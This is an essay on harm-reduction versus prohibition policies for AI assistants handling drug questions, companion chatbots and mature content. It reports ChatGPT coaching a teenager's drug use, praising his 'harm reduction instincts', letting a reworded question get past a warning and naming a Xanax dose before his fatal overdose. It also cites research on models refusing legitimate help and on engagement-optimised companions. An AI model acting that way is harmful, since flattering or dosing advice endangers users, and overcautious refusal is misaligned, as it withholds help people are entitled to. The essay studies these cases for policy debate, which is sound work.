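# Harm reduction versus prohibition in AI assistant policy

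## What an assistant can do with a risky but legal request

Harm reduction and prohibition are two policies that the developer of an AI assistant can adopt toward requests that are legal but could hurt someone, most often the person making them. Under prohibition the assistant must refuse, while under harm reduction it helps and the developer adds measures meant to limit the harm. Both terms come from drug and alcohol policy, where doctors, governments and drug users have argued about this choice for roughly a century.

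Three requests illustrate the choice. A man who plans to take two recreational drugs on the same night asks whether they are safe together. A woman who lives alone asks a chatbot to be her romantic partner, and wants the relationship to last for years. She wants a *companion chatbot*, meaning one that people build or use for a continuing emotional relationship. A reader asks for a short story with explicit sex between two invented adults. The story is *mature content*, meaning lawful material for adults, which also includes graphic violence in fiction.

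Each of these is a *risky but legal use*, a lawful use of an assistant that could harm someone. (Asking about drugs is lawful in most countries, even where taking them is a crime.) They differ in what the assistant supplies. The man already has his drugs and will probably take them anyway, so an answer only gives him information. In the other two cases, the assistant supplies the partner and the story themselves. A refusal would leave the man with his drugs, but it would deprive the woman of the partner, or at least of the one this developer could have offered.

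### Where the two terms come from

Marlatt's *Harm Reduction* (1996) traces the idea to the Rolleston Committee of the 1920s, a group of British physicians who recommended that doctors prescribe narcotics to some addicts so that they could lead useful lives. The modern movement started among drug users. In 1980, users of hard drugs in Rotterdam founded the Junkiebond, a kind of trade union, and its lobbying led to Amsterdam's first needle exchange in 1984. The city's health service delivered clean needles in bulk once a week, and the Junkiebond handed them out and collected the used ones. After AIDS arrived, the number of needles exchanged rose from 100,000 in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988. Liverpool hosted the first international conference on harm reduction in 1990.

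The International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010) defines harm reduction as policies that aim to reduce the health, social and economic damage of drug use "without necessarily reducing drug consumption", which became the standard definition. The group is now called Harm Reduction International, and its current statement, also titled *What is Harm Reduction?*, aims to reduce the damage done by drug laws as well and rejects any requirement that people stop using drugs before they get support. *Harm reduction* therefore means accepting that a risky activity will continue and trying to reduce the damage it does, without making abstinence a condition of help.

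Marlatt called abstinence an ideal outcome, but he objected that most American treatment programmes turned away patients who were still using drugs. People therefore had to stop using drugs before they could get help stopping.

Harm reduction has also been applied to alcohol. *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy* (Single, 1996) describes Scottish pubs that introduced glasses that crumble when they break, so that nobody could use the shards in a fight. It also describes a liquor store in Edmonton, Canada, that the provincial liquor board opened early in the morning so that severely dependent drinkers would buy beverage alcohol instead of drinking shoe polish. The board did this even though it expected them to drink more beverage alcohol as a result.

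*Prohibition* means forbidding or withholding an activity altogether. The best-known case is the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which the states ratified in January 1919 and which took effect a year later. It banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of liquor for drinking, but did not mention drinking itself (Constitution Annotated, *Eighteenth Amendment*, 2022). The amendment was repealed in December 1933, but national drug prohibition continued. Levine (2001), in *The secret of world-wide drug prohibition*, traced US drug prohibition to the alcohol ban, whose agents were the first to enforce the drug ban. By the time he wrote, every country in the world banned the production and sale of cannabis, cocaine and opiates.

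### Each word covers several policies

Levine arranged drug bans along a continuum. He put American crack cocaine law near one end, when it imposed five years in prison for a first offence of possessing five grams. He put Dutch cannabis policy at the other. Selling cannabis is formally a crime under that policy, but licensed cafés may sell small amounts to adults if they do not advertise. Prohibition and harm reduction can also coexist. For example, Amsterdam gave out needles for injecting heroin while heroin stayed illegal.

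Harm reduction is, if anything, the looser term. Single complained in 1996 that it had no accepted definition, and the National Harm Reduction Coalition still declined to offer a universal one in its *Foundational Principles Central to Harm Reduction* (2021). Collins and Clifasefi (2026), in *Harm-reduction Approaches for Alcohol Use*, object that colleagues now apply the label to almost anything that does some good, including acupuncture. They distinguish "little hr", treatment that lowers harm by getting people to drink less or stop, from "big HR", which targets the harm directly, whether or not the drinking changes. They draw this distinction for treatments. If it were applied to policy, the alcohol tax, one of their own leading examples, would count as "little hr", because it lowers harm largely by lowering consumption. A daily time limit on a companion chatbot is similarly ambiguous,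 but it counts as harm reduction in the sense used here because it does not require anyone to give the chatbot up.

A little arithmetic helps to keep these aims apart. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction* gives a formula from the drug-policy scholars MacCoun and Reuter:

total harm = harmfulness per use × intensity per user × prevalence of use

Prohibition mainly aims to reduce prevalence, the number of people who do something at all. Harm reduction in the strict sense aims to reduce the harm per use. *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) treats reducing intensity, or how often people do it, as a separate strategy called "quantity reduction", but stresses that the strategies can be combined. If safeguards halve the harm of each hour with a companion chatbot, but official permission doubles the number of users and the average hours per user stay the same, total harm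 is unchanged.

That example depends on a link between the terms that the National Academies also flag. If an activity becomes safer, or merely looks safer, more people may start it and fewer may stop. *Induced use* is use that happens only because a product is permitted, promoted or made to seem safe. Refusals can lead to *displacement*, the movement of refused users to another supplier or source. A developer that denies the woman her partner sees prevalence fall on its own servers, but can't tell from that whether it has fallen elsewhere.

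### From full refusal to unrestricted help

An assistant gives a *refusal* when it declines to do all or part of what was asked. At the strict end of the range, the man who asks about his two drugs gets a full refusal and nothing more. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason the assistant gives: none, inability, the company's rules, or the wrongness of the request. The man learns equally little about the drugs in each case, but he is also reprimanded if the assistant tells him his request is wrong.

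An assistant can instead refuse and refer him elsewhere. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) presents refusals of this kind for several areas, including substance use. Each combines a gentle refusal, a brief self-help step, a referral to outside services and a short supportive closing. How much this helps him depends on the referral. If he is referred only to a clinic that insists he stop, and he will not, he gains nothing, which was Marlatt's complaint about American treatment. The assistant could instead refer him to a drug-checking service, where staff test drugs for contaminants. It would then be declining to practise harm reduction itself but sending him to someone who will.

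The next option is a *safe completion*, which gives the safe part of what was asked and withholds the dangerous part. The assistant might tell the man that the combination is dangerous, what kind of danger it is and which symptoms mean he should call an ambulance, but nothing about amounts or timing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond this way. One scoring model rates each answer's safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward is the product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it isn't very helpful. The model does best by helping as far as the rules allow, though a refusal that offers good alternatives can also score well.

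OpenAI developed the method especially for *dual-use* questions, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. Yuan and colleagues use the example of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could be for a firework display or a bomb. A general answer is safer in that case because the danger lies in the details. With the drug question, however, details may protect someone who is going to take both drugs regardless, and Harm Reduction International puts information on safer drug use first in its list of services. A developer that wants safe completions for drug questions still has to decide which information is safe to include.

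The assistant can also answer in full and attach a warning. It tells the man how the drugs interact and how people who combine them lower the risk, and says plainly that not combining them is safer. A warning is one kind of *safeguard*, a measure that lowers the harm of a permitted use. Other safeguards include age checks, usage limits and referrals to help. Assistants already give this kind of advice. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four models about filtering oral medicines for injection. Some gave usable information, but accuracy varied greatly.

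The developer can also reserve the full answer for verified adults. This requires *age assurance*, any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is an adult. The man gets his answer once the system has placed him above the age limit, while a fifteen-year-old who types the same words gets a refusal or a safe completion. A more permissive option is unrestricted help, which gives anyone who asks the full answer without a warning.

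Harm reduction falls between refusal and unrestricted help. Unrestricted help accepts that the activity will continue but does nothing about the damage, though critics and enthusiasts both sometimes talk as if it were harm reduction. The safe completion is a borderline case because it is partly a refusal. Both camps accept that *over-refusal*, the refusal of a request that would have been safe and useful to answer, is a fault, but they disagree about which refusals count as over-refusal.

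The other two requests fit the same range less neatly. A safe completion of the explicit story could easily be a love story that leaves out the sex. The safe part of the woman's request is much less clear, since a friendly chatbot that will talk with her every evening but won't call itself her partner has arguably withheld everything she asked for.

### Whose risk, and whose rule

In all three cases most of the danger is *self-regarding risk*, which falls only on the person who chooses it. This makes the dispute hard, because a company that protects a customer from his own decision can be accused of paternalism, while few people object when it declines to help one customer hurt another. Philosophers take that charge much more seriously when the decision is informed, competent and free ("hard" paternalism) than when it is not ("soft" paternalism).

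A request that seems to risk only the user's welfare may also endanger others. The man with the two drugs may be planning to drive home or to spike a friend's drink, and the assistant sees only his words. Public-health harm reduction also addressed both kinds of risk. The International Harm Reduction Association dates the movement's rise to the fear that HIV would spread among *and from* people who inject drugs. Clean needles protected sexual partners and strangers as well as the people who used them. Preventing contagion is a reason to support needle exchange but not romance with a chatbot, so anyone who cites the precedent to defend such romance can rely only on the argument from the user's own welfare.

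A company's refusal is also much more limited than a state's ban. Levine described drug prohibition as a worldwide system of state power, backed by police and prisons. A developer's rule covers only its own product, and the worst it can usually do to a customer is close an account. The Eighteenth Amendment is a fair comparison in one respect, since it also restricted supply and not drinking itself, but it bound every brewer in the country, not just one. Because one developer's refusal takes less freedom from the user, it is easier to justify but probably prevents less harm. The difference shrinks if all the large developers adopt the same rule, and disappears if a law compels them to, because the companies are then carrying out a state's ban.

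Neither side of the dispute would permit sexual material involving minors, or sexual images of real people without their consent. Barmina and colleagues, who aim to make refusals more helpful, still have the assistant withhold help with child sexual abuse material and focus on protecting potential victims. The harm reduction case for tolerating a risk starts from a person who has chosen to take it, so it doesn't support a compromise here. Checking the user's age or showing the user a warning can't supply the consent of a child or of a stranger in a photograph.

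## The case for permitting risky uses under safeguards

Supporters of harm reduction start from the prediction that people will ask anyway. In November 2023 Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old in California, asked ChatGPT how much kratom would give him a strong high. Kratom is a plant drug, widely sold in the United States, that can suppress breathing at higher doses. He said he could find little about it online and did not want to overdose by accident. ChatGPT answered that it could not give guidance on using substances and told him to see a health care professional. Eleven seconds later he typed "Hopefully I don't overdose then" and closed the tab. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) describes the chat logs, which his mother later gave to reporters.

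On the harm reduction view, that refusal ended a conversation in which ChatGPT could have lowered Nelson's risk. He had told it what he planned to take and what he was afraid of, so it could have described the signs of an overdose or the drugs that make kratom more dangerous. Refusing did not take the kratom away from him. He came back to ChatGPT repeatedly over the next eighteen months, got far more permissive answers, and died of an overdose at 19. Both sides of the dispute now cite his case as support for their position.

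Supporters also argue that judgement drives people away from help. In *Time for a chat*, published in Drink and Drugs News, British drug workers list stigma, shame and fear of the law among the reasons people avoid their services. Rhana Hashemi, founder of the drug education project Know Drugs, describes a similar problem among teenagers in Virdi's *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose*. She says that when schools and other institutions offer only a "no use" message, young people stop trusting them and keep looking for information without an adult to guide them.

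Harm-reduction workers call their approach *meeting people where they are*. They help with what a person is doing and wants to know, and let the person decide whether to change anything else. A man who asks about two drugs gets an answer about them, and if he later wants to stop, he already knows someone he can ask.

Doctors have practised harm reduction for years. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026), Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon note that American physicians risk prosecution if they prescribe a Schedule I drug, the most tightly banned class, but no federal law stops them from counselling a patient who takes one. The American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends such counselling, and courts have required doctors to warn patients about dangerous interactions with illegal drugs they already use. Etkin and Joralemon want AI assistants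 to follow the same practice and call a blanket refusal an "abdication" that pushes patients towards less reliable sources.

Withholding information can also hurt people directly. Gringras reports in *Defensive AI* that most leading models hedge when a layperson describes symptoms, but give a physician the full clinical picture for the same symptoms. The layperson has fewer other places to find this information.

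### From the pharmacy counter to the chatbot

A 2026 essay in an American law review turns these intuitions into rules derived from the legal duties of pharmacists. It argues that American courts spent four decades building harm reduction into pharmacy law without using the term. Courts once treated a pharmacy like a warehouse that only had to hand over what the doctor ordered. The argument rests mainly on four cases.

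In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), Patricia Riff had been prescribed headache suppositories with instructions that gave the time between doses but no maximum. She used dozens and suffered toxic effects. The pharmacy argued that it had followed the doctor's order, but a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected this defence, holding that each member of a healthcare team is "to a limited extent, his brother's keeper". The jury put 65 per cent of the fault on the pharmacy. The essay concludes that a duty arises whenever someone gives drug information to a person who will rely on it, and that a chatbot giving personal advice does this.

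In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court recognised a narrow duty for a pharmacy to warn when it already holds the relevant facts about the patient. Wal-Mart's computer had a record of Heidi Happel's allergy to aspirin and related painkillers, and it raised an alert when she brought in a prescription for one of them. The pharmacist overrode the alert, nobody warned her, and she had an allergic reaction. The court weighed how foreseeable and how likely the injury was, how heavy a burden a duty to warn would impose, and what would follow from imposing it. The burden was light, since a phone call to the doctor or a word to the patient would have been enough. A user who tells a chatbot that he has taken kratom and asks about adding Xanax, a sedative, has also supplied the relevant facts, and the chatbot can warn him with even less effort than a phone call takes.

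In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling prescriptions for dangerous drugs when a customer uses them unreasonably faster than prescribed. One early refill might mean nothing, but by the fifth the pharmacist can't claim not to have noticed. By analogy, an assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations should notice when the user's drug use is getting worse.

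In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), CVS gave a customer a short list of warnings for the drug trazodone that left out a significant side effect. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that chooses to provide drug information must make it complete and accurate, and the customer won $357,000. The essay treats the ruling as a rule against incomplete warnings, which can make people think someone has already dealt with the danger.

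The law is less settled than this sequence of cases suggests. American courts have repeatedly declined to recognise a legal relationship between pharmacist and patient, and without one a general duty to warn is hard to establish. A pharmacy that gives no warning has also still supplied the drug, unlike a chatbot that declines to answer. The four cases are therefore good guides to what a developer owes a user once its assistant answers, but they do not show that the assistant has to answer, and a cautious company lawyer could read *Cottam* as a reason for it to say nothing.

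The essay's argument for answering depends on the claim that refused users end up worse off. It concedes that no published study has measured where they go after a chatbot refuses them, or whether they fare better or worse.

### Five principles, and a line at facilitation

The essay asks five things of an assistant that receives drug questions:

1. It refuses only where the risk is acute, such as requests for help in raising a dose or in taking a combination that medicine clearly rules out. This is the pharmacist's duty in *Hooks*.
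2. Whatever it does tell the user is accurate and complete, and covers interactions, signs of overdose and safer ways of using. The essay bases this on *Cottam* and on a 1990 federal statute that made counselling part of a pharmacist's job.
3. It warns without scolding, and tells the user where to get care (*Happel*).
4. The company keeps only the data that an immediate safety measure needs. People often ask a chatbot because they don't want a record of their drug use, and storing every conversation for use in court would scare them off.
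5. The assistant is open about being an AI and about what it doesn't know, much as a pharmacist has to make clear that she is not a physician.

The first and fourth principles are in tension. To notice that someone's drug use has worsened over a year, an assistant must remember a year of conversations, which is what people with a stigmatised habit may least want a company to have. The essay limits the duty to what the assistant already retains and requires no surveillance across sessions, so an assistant that retains nothing would have no duty to notice.

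For illegal drugs, the essay separates information from facilitation. An assistant may explain interactions and overdose symptoms, describe safer practices, and direct people to treatment, drug checking or naloxone, the medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. It may not say where to buy drugs, how to make them or how to avoid the police, and it may not encourage use or write what amounts to a personal prescription for a Schedule I drug. This distinction follows *Conant v. Walters* (2002), in which a federal appeals court protected doctors who recommend marijuana to patients but did not extend that protection to prescribing it or helping patients obtain it. The essay adds that the law has been moving toward its position. In 2021 most states classed fentanyl test strips, which detect a powerful opioid in other drugs, as illegal paraphernalia, but by August 2024 at least 46 had legalised them.

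Etkin and Joralemon make a similar distinction but base it partly on the user's purpose. They want developers to train models to distinguish questions about staying safe from requests for help using drugs. Nelson's first question was both, because he wanted a strong high and wanted to survive it.

Because the line permits only information, the argument does not extend from drugs to companion chatbots or erotic stories. Anyone who wants to permit those under safeguards has to rely on the other part of the case, that people will find a supplier anyway and are better off with a careful one.

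### What ChatGPT told Sam Nelson

ChatGPT gradually moved from refusing Nelson to coaching him. In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine a high dose of Xanax with cannabis, and it told him he could not. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it told him how to do it. On another occasion it helped him plan a night on cough syrup, saying "Hell yes" and providing a playlist. When he said he might take more next time, it praised his "good harm reduction instincts".

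Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to tell ChatGPT that Nelson had taken an enormous amount of Xanax. ChatGPT called this a life-threatening emergency and urged them to get help. But the conversation lasted ten hours, and during it ChatGPT explained how Nelson could lower his tolerance to Xanax and told him that the drug could ease nausea from kratom. Later he asked whether taking the two together could blur his vision, and added that he did not want to hear about the dangers because he did not want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned that his nervous system might be slowing down, but called the feeling normal. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers, and would have said that the worry was justified.

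Just after midnight on 31 May 2025, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a little Xanax would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants such as alcohol. It then suggested cold lemon water and lying propped up, and named an amount of Xanax to take if the symptoms felt intense. It also offered more help, perhaps with the antihistamine Benadryl, if he still felt sick in an hour. His mother found him not breathing that afternoon. He died from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, according to the toxicology report.

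According to the essay, ChatGPT went wrong after the warning. It should have refused to name an amount and explained that the two drugs strengthen each other's effects. It should have said that nausea could be a sign that his nervous system was failing, and that he might need medical attention. It should also have warned him plainly about his breathing, given him contact details for Poison Control and the federal substance-abuse agency, and told him that an AI could not assess his condition.

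That reply would have been a safe completion. A supporter of prohibition would also have withheld the amount, so the two policies differ on the last night only over the rest of the message. They differ much more over his first question, in 2023, where the essay's principles are less clear. Under those principles, ChatGPT could have described the signs of an overdose, but an amount that gives "a strong high" could count either as safer-use guidance or as help with taking more.

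The essay also leaves out the condition about alcohol. Nelson had been drinking, so he did not follow ChatGPT's advice as given. This weakens the claim that a half-warning misled him, but it does little to justify the advice, because Smolin says he would never recommend any amount of another depressant to someone on kratom. A pharmacist could also have asked Nelson whether he had been drinking, but ChatGPT stated a condition instead. Nelson had discussed mixing Xanax with alcohol in earlier chats, and if any of that was still in ChatGPT's memory, the reasoning in *Happel* would have required a warning specific to him.

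### Whether the case proves the opposite

Many people take Nelson's death as proof that a general assistant should not discuss drug use at all. They think the curt refusal he got in 2023 was the best answer he ever received, and that every later harm came from the chatbot no longer refusing. Rob Eleveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, which lobbies for AI regulation, says there is a "zero percent" chance that general-purpose models could ever be safe on such questions, because their makers trained them on everything on the internet, including its falsehoods. The version Nelson used scored 32 per cent on realistic health conversations in OpenAI's own tests. The company has acknowledged that a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows longer, and Nelson's conversations were very long. Smolin adds that an AI fails to ask the follow-up questions a clinician would ask and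 can't read a patient's body language.

The essay argues that chatbots should be judged by whether accurate information with suitable warnings leaves people safer than what they would otherwise have, which may be a forum, a video or a friend who knows no pharmacology. It accepts that chatbots are worse than physicians but considers that the wrong comparison. It also cites research on needle exchanges and naloxone as evidence that these measures save lives without increasing drug use.

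The essay is right to compare an assistant's answer with the alternatives, and the last night gives its argument some support. Nelson had already taken the kratom and had Xanax available, and a bare refusal would have left him with both and with no warning about alcohol. But the essay also assumes that people who ask for safety information have already decided to use drugs, and the logs don't support that assumption. ChatGPT helped Nelson plan later binges and encouraged him to take more. It may have induced some of his drug use, so a fair comparison has to include those months as well as the final question. Comparing a well-designed assistant with Reddit also settles little, because Nelson was using ChatGPT as it was in the spring of 2025.

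His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the complaint accuses the chatbot of having "actively recommended" the mixture. Gizmodo reported that the parents are seeking damages and a pause of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's feature for medical questions. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of their lawyers says ChatGPT did not give "even the most basic warning" that the mix could be fatal. That claim is hard to reconcile with the log, in which ChatGPT calls the combination dangerous.

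No court appears to have ruled on the parents' claims yet. California has combined several suits over GPT-4o, the model Nelson used, into a single proceeding in San Francisco. It is unclear whether this suit is among them because Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* does not name them. OpenAI has argued in other cases that product liability law does not apply to ChatGPT. CINA Radio's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026) reports that Nelson's mother took the matter to Congress in September 2026 and asked who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice.

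### What harm-reduction workers want instead

Most harm reduction professionals who have commented on Nelson's death do not defend ChatGPT. Joshua White, who founded a telephone support line for people on psychedelics, told Virdi that validation is part of harm reduction but is sometimes dangerous, and that a human can sense when it is. In Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs asks for human supervision of any such tool, and for people who use drugs to take part at every stage from design to evaluation. Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health told the magazine about a 2024 study in which clinicians often rated chatbots' answers to questions about drug use and recovery as warm and high-quality. Some of the answers nevertheless endorsed detoxing at home in situations that require medical supervision, and these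 errors were more dangerous because the chatbots sounded competent and people were more likely to believe them.

These workers tend to favour a purpose-built tool backed by people. The British charity Cranstoun runs one called Drugbot, a free and anonymous chatbot for adults in the United Kingdom. The technology company Substancy built it to draw on sources that its staff select and check by hand. In an example invented by the makers, a concertgoer who is high on cocaine asks about taking a strong MDMA pill. Drugbot tells her that the safest course is not to take it, then explains how to lower the risk if she does, starting with waiting for the cocaine to wear off. It won't discuss buying or making drugs. Paige Hoe of Cranstoun calls it "the doorway, not the destination", and it steers users towards human help if they mention a wound, signs of an overdose or a first injection.

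Drugbot answered more than 20,000 messages in ten months, its makers report in Drink and Drugs News' *Screen time*. Staff can't read them all, so a panel of experts scores a sample of anonymous conversations. In one serious error the makers describe, Drugbot treated swallowing steroids as less harmful than injecting them, as with many other drugs, because it lacked information about the liver damage that swallowed steroids can cause. The team made it refuse all steroid questions until they had given it better information and tested it. Users also opened its directory of local services 735 times between August and the time of writing, though this doesn't show that they visited a service. These results are encouraging, but they come from Drugbot's makers, and nobody has compared its users with similar people who didn't use it.

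The workers disagree about dosing advice, the kind of answer that mattered most in Nelson's case. Cranstoun says Drugbot can inform people about dosage, among other subjects. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, who founded the education group Rebel Harm Reduction, told Virdi it is a misconception that harm-reduction workers can safely give dosing advice at all. Kellye believes camaraderie is what saves lives.

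Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano, two of Drugbot's developers, argue in *Curated, Not Scraped* that no general chatbot should count as a ready-made harm-reduction service, however careful its instructions. They have an interest in saying so because they sell the alternative, but Durjava and Curtis have no such product and ask for much the same safeguards. A developer could take this as a reason to keep refusing drug questions and send them to a specialist tool, but that only works where one exists. Australia has a drug-information chatbot called dib, developed with clinicians and people who have used drugs, according to the Australian Government's *Helping people access drug and alcohol information safely*. Drugbot opened to the public in December 2023, a month after Nelson's first question, but only in the United Kingdom.

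## The case for refusing them

Supporters of prohibition want an assistant to refuse some requests even when the user has no specialist tool, such as Drugbot, to turn to. They campaign mostly about companion chatbots and sexual content, and most ask for a ban only for minors. But several of their reasons would apply equally to adults, and a few groups accept this and want refusal for everyone.

### Designs that need a categorical limit

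Some critics think certain products are dangerous because of how companies build them, so no safeguard can make them safe. J. B. Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, makes part of this case in *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A companion chatbot can remember personal details for months, adapt to a user's mood and apologise for nagging because it "missed" the user. Users who become more attached stay longer and are more likely to pay for more access. Branch wants to ban certain emotionally immersive companions for minors outright, like existing bans on selling them tobacco and alcohol. If Congress won't pass a ban, Branch would accept outside audits, heavier liability and trained humans who step in during a crisis.

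Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, took the argument further in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, Issues in Science and Technology's forum of replies to Branch. He says some AI systems need "red lines", meaning categorical limits on their design and release. He argues that a company can't count on fixing a companion after release, because its output is unbounded and its makers optimise it to keep people talking. He adds that users who have come to depend on a companion find it hard to switch it off. Rotenberg calls a ban on such companions for minors "the starting point, not the ceiling", and supports the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress that would impose one.

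Child-safety groups mostly limit their objections to minors' use of AI companions. Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, says in the same forum that companions are unsafe for anyone under 18. *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI, who wants a law banning companions for minors. *Why Your Teen Shouldn't Be Using AI Companions*, from the suicide-prevention charity the Jed Foundation, calls for the same ban. The charity also advises young adults to avoid companions but leaves the choice to them. According to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 to bar companies from offering companions to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The companion company Character.AI had already announced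 in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for minors. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an anti-pornography group, called that change wise in *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025).

In their contribution to the forum, also summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph reply that blocking access entirely does harm of its own, because today's teenagers will need to be fluent with AI. They attribute the problem to unclear roles, since a chatbot that helps with calculus can drift into being a friend and then a therapist without anyone choosing that. They would make a minor pick the chatbot's role at the start of each conversation and lock it, with different duties for a tutor and a companion. They would still disable the companion role below a certain age, so they disagree with Rotenberg partly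 about how wide the ban should be. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, rejects blanket bans more firmly and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards.

Other researchers treat the dangerous traits as design choices that could be changed. UT Austin Computer Science, in an account of Brad Knox's research, suggests a planned ending in which the companion matures and leaves. That might help a teenager, but it would be an odd offer to a woman who wants a partner for years. She is asking for memory, affection and constant availability, and may not want a companion without them.

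Rotenberg's reasoning also covers people whom an age limit would miss. A fellow of the Gerontological Society of America points out in the forum that consent means little for someone with dementia who can't tell that a companion is a machine. The fellow asks for safety standards and independent oversight, but not a ban. The argument is weakest against answers to drug questions, because someone who asks how two drugs interact wants a fact, and the assistant can give it without building any attachment.

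### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

A fixed rule may also fail less often than the judgement of an assistant that can't see the user. Legal scholars call a command a *rule* if lawmakers settle its content in advance, as with a speed limit, and a *standard* if a court or an official works it out after people have acted, as with a ban on dangerous driving. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule takes more work to write, because someone has to think through the cases beforehand, while a standard takes more work to apply. Rules are therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

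Kaplow's argument for rules seems to suit an assistant, which gets the same drug questions over and over, but he was writing about courts and citizens, who spend time and money on every case. A model can weigh each question quickly and at almost no expense, so a developer has more reason to worry about how often it misjudges them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says that rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. All three conditions held in Sam Nelson's chats, where a mistake could be fatal, long conversations may have weakened ChatGPT's judgement, and a reworded question was enough to get round a warning. ChatGPT also had no way to check what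 he typed. A rule against naming any amount of Xanax to someone who has taken kratom would have stopped the worst advice of his last night, if ChatGPT had followed it.

Such a rule would be *overinclusive*, because it would also restrict people it wasn't aimed at, such as a nurse checking a patient's chart. It would also be *underinclusive*, because it would miss any dangerous advice that its writers didn't foresee. And the model would still have to recognise which requests the rule covers, so a user might evade it by rewording a question.

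*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found evidence of overinclusive refusal when it tested 18 model configurations with requests for help evading rules that were illegitimate, unjust, absurd or open to a justified exception. In 57.5 per cent of cases, the models engaged with the reason the rule should not apply but still declined to help. Requests to break rules differ from requests about drugs or companions, but the result suggests that a model with safety training may go on refusing after it has identified a good reason to help.

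A standard can also use information that a rule has to ignore. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, a regulator who sets a standard first sees what people do and can infer how costly compliance is for each of them. The regulator can then set more suitable requirements than a rule fixed in advance would. Similarly, by the fifth message of a conversation, an assistant knows much more about the user than any rule's author did. But this information comes from the user, who can lie.

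Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to rules and keeps absolute rules for a few things, such as help with biological weapons. Askell and colleagues worry that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour elsewhere. If training taught Claude to always recommend professional help to people, even when that didn't help them, it might come to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that training a model on values instead of rules leaves gaps in governance.

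Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told Hendrix that he wants "strong, bright line rules" for AI companies, including a ban on chatbots that act as licensed professionals. His rules would protect adults as well as children. One advantage of written rules is that outsiders can read them. Reuters could expose Meta's policy of allowing "romantic or sensual" chats with children because the company had written it down. The same case shows that a written rule can be badly wrong, and that it matters who drafts it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording in state laws that would exempt some of their key products.

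The argument for rules is convincing for a few narrow instructions where a mistake can kill, and even the pharmacy-law essay accepts those refusals. It is much less convincing for a whole subject such as drug use, because a rule that broad would have withheld the signs of an overdose from Nelson as well as the doses.

### One policy for hundreds of millions of people

A developer's policy applies to everyone who sends the same kind of message, so a rare harm can affect a great many people, whereas a doctor's misjudgment harms one patient. Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology made this point to Hendrix about emotional harm from chatbots, saying that even if only a vulnerable 10 per cent of users are at risk, that could be tens of millions of people. She added that people can become vulnerable through age or a personal crisis, so a single check at sign-up would miss many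 of them. Joshi concludes that companies should apply stricter safeguards while the evidence is emerging, but she does not call for refusal.

Askell and colleagues turn the same thought into an exercise in which Claude imagines that 1,000 people have sent it the same message and chooses the best single response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one person in a million could use its help to harm others. Their document sets no such threshold for people who risk only themselves. If someone decides on a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision.

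A large number of users does not by itself favour refusal, because refusals happen on the same scale. Suppose that 100 million people ask about mixing drugs, and that answering leads to serious harm for one in every 100,000, or 1,000 people. If refusing leads to serious harm for two in every 100,000, because they go ahead without a warning, it harms 2,000. With ten times as many users, both totals would be ten times larger, and the policy with the lower rate of harm would still be better.

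Scale makes mistakes harder to contain. A flaw in one model can recur in every similar conversation before anyone notices, whereas ten thousand pharmacists make different mistakes. This is a good reason to try a new permission on a small group first and to be able to withdraw it quickly.

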